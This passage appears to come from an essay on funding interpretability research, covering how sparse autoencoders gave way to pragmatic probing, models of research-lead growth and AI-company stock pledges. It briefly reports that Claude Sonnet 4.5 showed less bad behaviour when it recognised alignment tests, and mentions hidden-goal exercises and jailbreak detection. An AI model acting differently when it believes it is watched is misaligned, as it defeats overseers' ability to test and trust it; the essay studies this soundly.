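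If the checker passed only 1% of false findings, the experts would have about 55 findings to read, which would take 120 hours. Adding more agents would not reduce the time per true finding. A donor who plans to spend heavily on AI researchers later could therefore start paying for better checkers now. Building them would require many more test models with known answers, and people experienced enough to know which mistakes to plant.

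## Does early experience keep its value when methods change?

Someone who entered interpretability in 2020 learned to study single neurons in image networks. By 2022 newcomers were tracing circuits in small language models, and in 2024 many started with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If the field replaces its methods every two years, a late entrant never has more than about two years of methods to learn. Early experience might even be a handicap, because people get attached to the methods they became known for. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that some researchers were still interpreting small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, as he had in his work on clock arithmetic, and that he no longer thinks this is very productive.

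This objection is to the fourth premise of the case against late money, that the skills will still be needed when the money comes. SAEs are a good test of that premise because much of the field adopted and then partly abandoned them within about two years, and some of the people involved have explained why.

### What SAEs promised

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use SAEs to separate these concepts, training each SAE on the model's activity as it processes up to billions of words. Any one concept is irrelevant to most text, so a direction that activates rarely but strongly probably represents a concept. Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours that because interpretability has no mathematical definition, researchers could train for sparsity, which does, and hope the results would be interpretable.

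The idea was not new, but two papers made it popular in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and others wrote one at MATS, supervised by Lee Sharkey, and Trenton Bricken led the other at Anthropic. Anthropic's team studied a tiny one-layer model and found three separate features for Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. One of them responded only when the string encoded ordinary text. Nanda says he would not have expected any of this. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then listed the bridge as an ingredient in spaghetti and meatballs.

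The larger hope was for a complete list of a model's concepts that people could search for signs of deception. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. That year it released a set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. According to Nanda, Gemma Scope took about as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, and about 20 petabytes of storage. That much computing power was modest by 2024 standards, but interpretability teams rarely used so much.

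Researchers soon found faults in SAEs. Training rewards an SAE for using as few features as possible, so a feature for words beginning with E may stop responding to "elephant", because the elephant feature already implies the first letter. The E feature then has an arbitrary list of exceptions. Later designs reduced this problem, but it was harder to decide how good an SAE had to be. Researchers mostly measured how accurately it rebuilt the model's activity with a given number of features, and nobody knew what accuracy they would need to catch a deceptive model.

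### A test against a plain probe

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, reported comparing two kinds of probe on a practical task, detecting harmful requests even when they came with a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). Ordinary probes could use all of the model's activity at a given point, while SAE probes could use only a few SAE features. The researchers expected the SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

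They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, using four jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with two new jailbreaks. The test included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The ordinary probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

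SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. An early version had questions only among the harmless prompts, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team noticed because one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, found that simple methods could also uncover such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

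Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise, thought the DeepMind test was weak evidence about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe generalise. Nanda replied that the test was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, which included several failed applications and a growing list of faults. SAEs still do well when researchers don't know what they are looking for. For example, one group used SAEs to suggest why people click on some headlines and not others, and the SAEs beat the established methods.

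### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Researchers now choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a *proxy task*, a task on today's models that they can use to measure progress toward that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including methods that don't use the model's internals. The team aims to drop an open-ended exploration after two weeks if it shows no promise.

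Its main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team weakened this recognition by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite all the work that had gone into them.

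Google DeepMind's team also admitted to significant tactical errors. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' scores, and thinks it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on proxy tasks. This is good evidence for the objection, because the team is one of the most experienced in the field, and someone who arrived in 2025 could skip most of that work.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that reverse engineering is still viable, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that more faithfully match what the model does. His team trained small language models with most of their parameters set to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others and the circuits are much easier to follow. But Google DeepMind sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the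 best ordinary ones.

Anthropic also continued this line of work, and in March 2025, within days of DeepMind's negative results, it published traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations made with a relative of the SAE. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the second line. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

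The safety argument for ambitious work is that a deceptive plan could sit in any part of a model that nobody understands. The historical argument is that ambitious programmes produce useful tools, as they did with SAEs. Nanda doesn't share this view but told 80,000 Hours that it was fairly reasonable. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supported the historical argument by citing Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. That is true, but people remember Newton and Darwin because their theories worked. DeepMind's team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop. If it succeeds, some of the early circuit researchers' expertise will become more valuable again.

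### Which skills survived?

Skill at tuning SAEs lost the most value. By 2024 a specialist could choose between several designs and knew how to adjust the training penalty so that fewer features were constantly active. Smith and colleagues tried several ways of training SAEs on chat data and found little difference between them on the harmful-request task. The specialist's knowledge is still useful for methods that grew out of SAEs and for judging when to trust a feature, but far fewer projects depend on it.

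Experience with causal experiments kept its value. Steering Sonnet 4.5, for example, needed the same care as activation patching. If a model misbehaves after researchers change its internal activity, it may have stopped recognising that it is being tested, or the change may have damaged it. Google DeepMind describes distinguishing these explanations as a core difficulty, and compares designing a good patching experiment to choosing the smallest change to a prompt that will test an idea.

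Knowing how transformers work also remained useful. Smith and colleagues had to choose where in the model to put their probe, and they got good results by reading the activity at the marker that ends the user's message, probably because the model gathers information about the whole request there. Someone who had spent 2022 tracing how attention moves information between words would have thought of that position early.

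Reading the data and trying simple baselines became more important. Both are easy to describe, and researchers had known about them for years, yet experienced people neglected them. Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers, including its own team, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques. Newcomers can learn about this bias quickly, but it takes longer to form the habit of trying a simple method before getting attached to a complex one.

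The pragmatic turn also changed how much judgement a project needs. With a good proxy task, a beginner finds out within days whether a method works. Google DeepMind says open-ended exploration takes more research taste, and advises people who repeatedly find nothing to switch to focused projects. Lindsey's team explores more freely. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two before the team found a direction that seemed to represent the model's usual persona. DeepMind's team attributes such successes to excellent taste and early access to new models, which few newcomers have.

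### Six directions at once

The field did not move as one from SAEs to pragmatic work. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations that now exist side by side:

| Orientation | Aim | Typical tools | Expected time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without fully understanding them | Probes, steering, tests of behaviour | Short |
| Ambitious | Work out completely how a model computes | Circuit discovery, increasingly strict tests | Long |
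| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Learning theory, snapshots of a model in training | Long |
| Across time | Predict and control what training will produce | Forecasts, changes to training | Medium |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves accurately | Training models to report on themselves | Medium |
| Automated | Analyse models on a large scale | SAEs, circuit discovery, AI agents | Short |

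A project can fit more than one of these approaches, and Barez and colleagues don't recommend any single one for every purpose. They rate ambitious work highest for resisting deception by the model but low for scaling to large models, and say its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

With this many directions, "an experienced interpretability researcher" is a vague description. An SAE specialist who moves into developmental work has to learn difficult mathematics, and a mathematician from outside the field might start ahead. Someone who has trained language models from scratch has an advantage in predicting what training will produce. A late funder could therefore recruit from several professions at once, and in some directions newcomers would have few veterans to catch up with. But someone would have to divide the money among the six directions, which Barez and colleagues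 call an open challenge, and a person who has seen only one approach is poorly placed to do that.

### Senior after three years

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that newcomers to a booming field can soon count as its veterans, "in ways that are not actually that related to how good you are". Fast growth alone can have this effect. If a field grows by 65% a year, roughly interpretability's rate from 2020 to 2025, and nobody leaves, someone who joins now will have been there longer than 78% of their colleagues after three years. In a field growing by 21% a year, like technical AI safety as a whole, it takes nearly eight years to reach the same rank. If the field grew tenfold in a year, anyone with a year's experience would be in the top tenth by seniority.

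This could mean that even senior interpretability researchers have little experience that is still useful. A veteran may have entered the field three years ago and spent half that time on a method that people have since dropped. If so, late entrants could catch up quickly, and a funder shouldn't pay much extra for someone who started early.

The other reading is that early entrants learned from mistakes that late entrants will repeat unless someone warns them. In the discussion that Marks joined, a participant in MATS's 2023 programme said his group had found that a very simple method worked well. They took the difference between the model's average activity on examples with a property and its average activity on examples without it. The result appeared as one figure in a longer paper, and he thought it should have received more attention. SAEs were just becoming popular, and his group never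 compared the method with them. Two years later, Anthropic's best direction for steering Sonnet 4.5 came from a similar subtraction.

I find the second reading more convincing for mistakes that nobody has written up, and the first for almost everything else.

DeepMind's team published its failures with SAEs, so a newcomer can now learn in an afternoon what the team took a year to learn. The MATS group's result was also public, but it helped few people while hardly anyone knew to look for it.

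### How much would a surge have to reproduce?

Suppose a share *s* of what researchers learn is tied to particular methods and goes out of date after *L* years, while the rest lasts. A veteran who has worked for *T* years then has (1 − *s*)*T* + *sL* years' worth of learning that is still useful. For six years' work and methods that last two years:

| Share tied to methods | Learning still useful |
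|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 4 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years |
| 100% | 2 years |

The last row states the objection in its strongest form. The SAE episode suggests that it goes too far, because causal experiments, baselines and knowledge of transformers all remained useful. No one knows what share of early experience loses its value, but it is probably smaller than the turnover of methods suggests. Nanda gives beginners at most a month to learn the standard tools, whereas learning to choose problems and recognise artefacts takes far longer. When methods change, people mostly lose what was quickest to learn. Even the researchers who spent 2024 tuning SAEs were also practising experimental design.

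Recruits in a surge would not have to learn all of the remaining skill from scratch, though. Google DeepMind says the habit of forming and testing rival explanations is hardly unique to interpretability, and a good experimental physicist or biologist already has it. Such a recruit would still need to learn how transformers work, which is well documented, and how results about them tend to mislead, which is only partly documented. The fourth premise therefore holds for much less skill than the veterans' years of service suggest, and much of that skill is judgement about errors specific to neural networks.

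## How many researchers could a sudden surge of money create, and how soon?

AI safety may already be in a funding surge. The table lists the field's five largest philanthropic funders. Some amounts are estimates from public grant lists and announcements.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
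| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The total rises from $525 million to about $1.7 billion in a year. Some money may be counted twice, because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provides more than half of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation's money is for a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

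Only a fraction of this reaches interpretability. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. About $400 million of that went to AI safety in public grants, and a little over $140 million to technical safety research. The $140 million covered several subjects, including interpretability, and nobody seems to publish a total for interpretability alone.

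### Promises of shares

Much larger sums could follow, because the leading AI companies are going public and some of their owners have promised to give away stock. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). Some had earlier expected a valuation of $2 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

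*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the promises made by Anthropic, its staff and its founders. The company has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. About half the staff take part in a donation scheme. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

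Anthropic's stock closed at $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). At that price, everything promised is worth about $275 billion.

That number could change a lot before anyone spends the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' pledge was worth $37.8 billion in March. By October it had reached nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders can also change their minds, since the pledge isn't legally binding.

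Most of the donors also cannot act yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The founders may have to wait until November 2027 before selling or giving away some of theirs. Employees who then move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account for future donations, face no deadline for passing the money on to a charity.

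OpenAI has not gone public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of the company, so its stake would be worth more than $300 billion even at the lower valuation. The foundation's three priorities are life sciences, support for civil society, and AI resilience, which includes model safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

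Berger estimated that this would likely add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the figure is a model projection and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. Only one of them has listed. The $40 billion also covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and equals about 6.5% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

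### How much would reach interpretability?

The Public Benefit Fund may contribute very little. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its interpretability research in-house because the work also has commercial value. The fund is for other things, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people.

Employees are a more likely source, since many of them know AI safety researchers and share their concerns. But some organisations won't take their money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, turns down donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its independence. A group that used interpretability to check Anthropic's claims about its own models might have to do the same.

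If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety and a tenth of that to interpretability, the field would get $400 million a year. At $400,000 a year per researcher, including computing and overheads, this would pay for 1,000 people, compared with perhaps 100 to 250 full-time jobs in 2025. All the inputs except the $40 billion are guesses.

Sceptics would assume a much lower rate of giving. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, as saying that the ultra-wealthy give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, the $275 billion in Anthropic stock would provide $3.3 billion a year for all causes. Under the same guesses about how donors divide the money, interpretability would get $33 million a year, enough for about 80 researchers.

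Past giving mostly supports the sceptics. SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* examines why so many very rich people give far less than they say they want to. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that such people tend to give little early on because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that donors who think AI is both dangerous and transformative should feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

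However, average giving rates are a poor guide to funding in a field this small. If the founders hold similar stakes, each one's pledge was worth almost $18 billion on 4 December. A founder who gave 1% of that to interpretability in one year could pay for more than 400 researchers. Funding for the field could therefore surge even if the sceptics are right about philanthropy as a whole.

The money may also arrive when there is least time to train anyone, because AI companies' shares are likely to be worth most when AI is advancing fast. If progress stalls, researchers would have more time, but donors would have less money to give.

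### Who would give the money away?

In 2025 Coefficient had three people assessing technical AI safety grants, so each handled about $47 million. The team had roughly tripled in size in a year, and its spending had grown from $40 million to over $140 million. Its members thought each dollar still did about as much good. If they were right, good proposals had previously gone unfunded because too few people were available to assess them.

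Probably between 30 and 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to move at least $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. It says that when it fails to fill a post, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

Critics doubt this, arguing that several established AI safety organisations could each use another $10 million and that it shouldn't take a year to make the grants. Coefficient replies that some of these organisations want to depend on it less, and that others have had a large grant recently or are waiting for a review. It would also use much of the extra staff time to find founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than judging an application.

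At Coefficient's 2025 rate, nine people could handle $400 million of interpretability grants. But some of them would need to tell promising interpretability proposals from plausible ones, and the people best at this are the research leads the field needs as supervisors. Generalists can do part of the work. Coefficient has hired good grantmakers straight from university, but it can take only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers.

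Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* suggests that the money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and asks whether there are enough talented people to run the organisations it would fund. In interpretability, those people would mostly be research leads.

### A model of research leads

Let *M*(*t*) be the number of research leads in year *t*. Each lead takes on *s* trainees a year, and a share *p* of the trainees become leads themselves after *L* years. A share *a* of existing leads leave each year. Then

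*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*)*M*(*t*) + *ps* × *M*(*t* + 1 − *L*).

The first term on the right is the number of leads who stay. The second is the number of new leads, which depends on how many people were available to supervise them *L* years earlier.

This example uses *s* = 2, *p* = 0.2, *L* = 3 and *a* = 0.05, and assumes 50 leads in year 0 and in each of the years before it. In year 1, 47.5 of the original leads remain and 20 trainees from three years earlier join them, for a total of 67.5. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has counted the research leads in interpretability, and there were certainly fewer three years ago than there are now, so assuming a constant 50 before year 0 makes growth in the first few years too fast.

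The table compares this base case with four alternatives:

- **More trainees:** from year 0, each lead takes on four trainees a year instead of two.
- **More trainees, lower success:** each lead takes on four, but *p* falls to 0.13.
- **Faster training:** *L* is one year instead of three, and always has been.
- **Outside recruits:** the base case continues, but from year 1 the field also gains 20 leads a year from other sciences.

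| Year | Base case | More trainees | More trainees, lower success | Faster training | Outside recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 88 |
| 2 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 91 | 123 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 106 | 123 | 157 |
| 4 | 122 | 168 | 136 | 166 | 204 |
| 5 | 149 | 227 | 173 | 224 | 263 |
| 6 | 182 | 311 | 219 | 303 | 333 |
| 7 | 222 | 430 | 279 | 409 | 418 |
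| 8 | 270 | 590 | 355 | 552 | 522 |
| Long-run growth | 22% | 37% | 27% | 35% | 22% |

Doubling the number of trainees does not change the number of leads in years 1 and 2, because the people who qualify in those years started before the money came. In year 3, the first larger group finishes and 40 people become leads instead of 20. By then the field has taken on about 400 extra trainees. Many of them will have done useful research, but a funder who needed supervisors within three years would have only 20 more.

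The gain could also disappear. The number of new leads depends on *p* multiplied by *s*, so if twice as many trainees are half as likely to succeed, the funder pays for twice as many people and gets no more new leads than in the base case. A fall in *p* is quite likely, since each trainee would get less attention and programmes would have to go further down their lists of applicants. The 0.13 in the table is 35% below the original 0.2, similar to the difference Xing and colleagues found between big and small research groups in how many trainees stayed in academia. With that fall, the field has 355 leads in year 8 instead of 590.

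To find the long-run growth rate, suppose the number of leads grows by the same factor *g* every year. Substituting this into the equation gives

*g*^*L* = (1 − *a*)*g*^(*L* − 1) + *ps*.

For the base case this is *g*³ = 0.95*g*² + 0.4, which gives *g* ≈ 1.22, or growth of about 22% a year. Outside recruits don't change this rate, because a fixed 20 people a year matter less as the field grows, but they make a big difference early on.

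Growth falls to 17% if training takes five years, or to 15% if 15% of leads leave each year instead of 5%. The success rate is the most worrying input. If it were 6%, as the three known team leads among Neel Nanda's first 50 MATS fellows might suggest, growth would be only about 6% a year. The starting number of leads only scales the results, so if the older community of language researchers brings the total to 150, every figure in the table triples except those in the last column.

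If interpretability's headcount kept growing 65% a year, as it has recently, while the number of leads grew 22% a year, the number of people per lead would double in a little over two years.

### What money can buy quickly

Computing power is the fastest resource to add. A funder can rent it within weeks, and an existing team can use it immediately to run larger experiments or more AI agents. Teams can hire software engineers within months, and ARENA and similar courses have already taught many people the standard tools. There are also far more graduates of AI safety fellowships than jobs for them. These resources help most when somebody already knows what to build, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

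Experienced people from nearby fields take perhaps a year to become ready to lead a team. A neuroscientist or machine learning professor has to finish existing commitments, learn how transformers work and get through a difficult first project. She could be ready sooner if the team's problem has a clear test, and later if the work is open-ended.

Beginners take several years to become research leads, counting from the start of the training programme rather than from the donor's promise. For example, if a founder of Anthropic can first sell her shares in November 2027, makes a grant six months later, and the programme opens in autumn 2028, its first research leads will be ready in autumn 2031, assuming that *L* is three years.

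Money can also bring an experienced interpretability researcher to a new team within a few months, but this doesn't increase the number of researchers in the field. If a new institute hires a research lead from a university interpretability group, the group loses that person. The field grows when teams train beginners or recruit researchers from other fields, such as physics.

Moving researchers between employers can still be worthwhile. A lead who spends half the week applying for grants might do twice as much research at a richer organisation, and one who leaves a company for a university might publish more and supervise more students. But moves can also slow the field's growth. If ten of the 50 leads took jobs in which they supervised nobody new, the average number of trainees per lead would fall from 2 to 1.6, and long-run growth would drop from 22% to 18%. This would happen even though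 no one had left the field, and the new employers would probably report that their expansion was going well.

A funder who wants to know what a surge has achieved should therefore ask where each new employee worked before. An organisation that grows from 20 people to 60 may have added 40 people to the field or hardly any.

### Six years or twenty

The optimistic case relies on recruiting existing researchers from elsewhere in machine learning. Machine learning has very many capable researchers, and interpretability needs so few that even 20 outside recruits a year would transform it. In the model, recruiting them produces more leads until year 7 than doubling the number of trainees does. The wartime Radiation Laboratory recruited this way.

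Optimists can also point to Marius Hobbhahn, who went from MATS fellow to founder and mentor within two and a half years. MATS has turned away many would-be mentors, so there may be unused capacity to supervise. Research managers and AI tutors could let each mentor take on more people without reducing the useful attention each person gets. If *L* is two years, *s* rises to 4 and *p* stays at 0.2, the number of leads would grow by 49% a year in the long run and increase tenfold in about six years.

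Pessimists would say that these examples are memorable exceptions, and that *p* would fall sharply in a larger intake. AI companies might also respond to the surge by offering leads even more money to stop supervising outsiders. With *L* = 4, *s* = 4, *p* = 0.08 and *a* = 0.1, long-run growth is only 12% a year, and a tenfold increase takes about twenty years.

Both sides could accept the equation, since they disagree about which values to put into it. The evidence on *L* is reasonable, because several people are publicly known to have become research leads in two or three years, although the typical time is probably longer. There is much less evidence on *p*, and almost none on how far it would fall if *s* rose quickly.

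The number of outside recruits is the other big uncertainty. The model counts each recruit as a full research lead after one year. Nanda's warning that taste from other fields often transfers poorly suggests some would take longer or never become leads. If only half succeeded, the field would have about 128 leads in year 3, still more than the 120 it would get by doubling the number of trainees.

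If the money has to produce results within three years, recruiting from outside seems more promising than training beginners. The argument about *p* and *L* matters much more to a funder with six years or more. It matters less if AI systems do most of the research, because research leads might then supervise software instead of trainees.

### Before the money arrives

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has spent months looking for barriers to growing quickly. Pollard reports that many of the poorest people don't have a phone, which was one barrier. The charity therefore raised investment to build up a supply of cheap phones, without knowing how much new money would come.

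In interpretability, the equivalent of the phones is people who can supervise. In the model, one additional lead in year 0 becomes about 1.9 leads by year 5, counting the people she trains and allowing for the chance that she leaves. A funder could pay for that lead now by supporting a good researcher who wants to start a group, or by freeing an existing lead from teaching or fundraising. Research managers, written guides and test models with known answers would also be more useful if they were ready before the newcomers arrived.

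A funder could also try out scientists from other fields in advance. It could pay 50 physicists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers to spend six months on an interpretability project with an experienced partner, after which most would return to their old jobs. At $400,000 a year each, this would cost about $10 million. Those who did well could come back quickly when more money was available, because they would already have completed their difficult first project. The funder would also have a much better idea of how many outside recruits can become research leads within a year. But the experienced partners would have less time for other trainees, so it might be sensible to start with ten scientists.

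Grantmakers need practice as well. A new donor could hire two or three people now, let them make small grants and see which ones work out. They could agree with existing organisations, before the shares unlock, on what each would do with twice its budget. Research leads could spend a few days a year reviewing the hardest proposals, which would take less time from their research than becoming full-time grantmakers.

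With prizes, funders could need less judgement before they spend. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. A prize for finding hidden goals in a set of specially trained models could attract people whom no grantmaker has heard of. But Google's prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon expired without a winner. Competitors also need money to live on while they work, so a prize would suit established teams better than a student who has just finished a course.

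Recruits will want to know how long the money will last. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities that had relied on grants from its foundation lost them. Transformer argues that Anthropic is different, because it has a real product and its employees earned their shares legitimately. Even so, a donor whose whole fortune is in one AI company could lose half of it in a bad year. Such a donor should sell enough stock to cover several years of salaries before asking anyone to leave a secure job.

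Donors who don't have to wait for a lock-up to end are in a particularly good position. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned that if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year, his own donations are worth more this year. An existing funder could pay for new groups through 2027 and let Anthropic's donors take over the running costs later, but it would need to be willing to keep paying if they didn't.

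MATS and similar programmes could also start recording what every trainee is doing three years after finishing, including those who left the field. This would cost little and finally give donors an estimate of *p*. If *p* were 20%, doubling the number of trainees might be a good use of the money. If it were nearer 6%, donors would do better to find out why before paying for more trainees.
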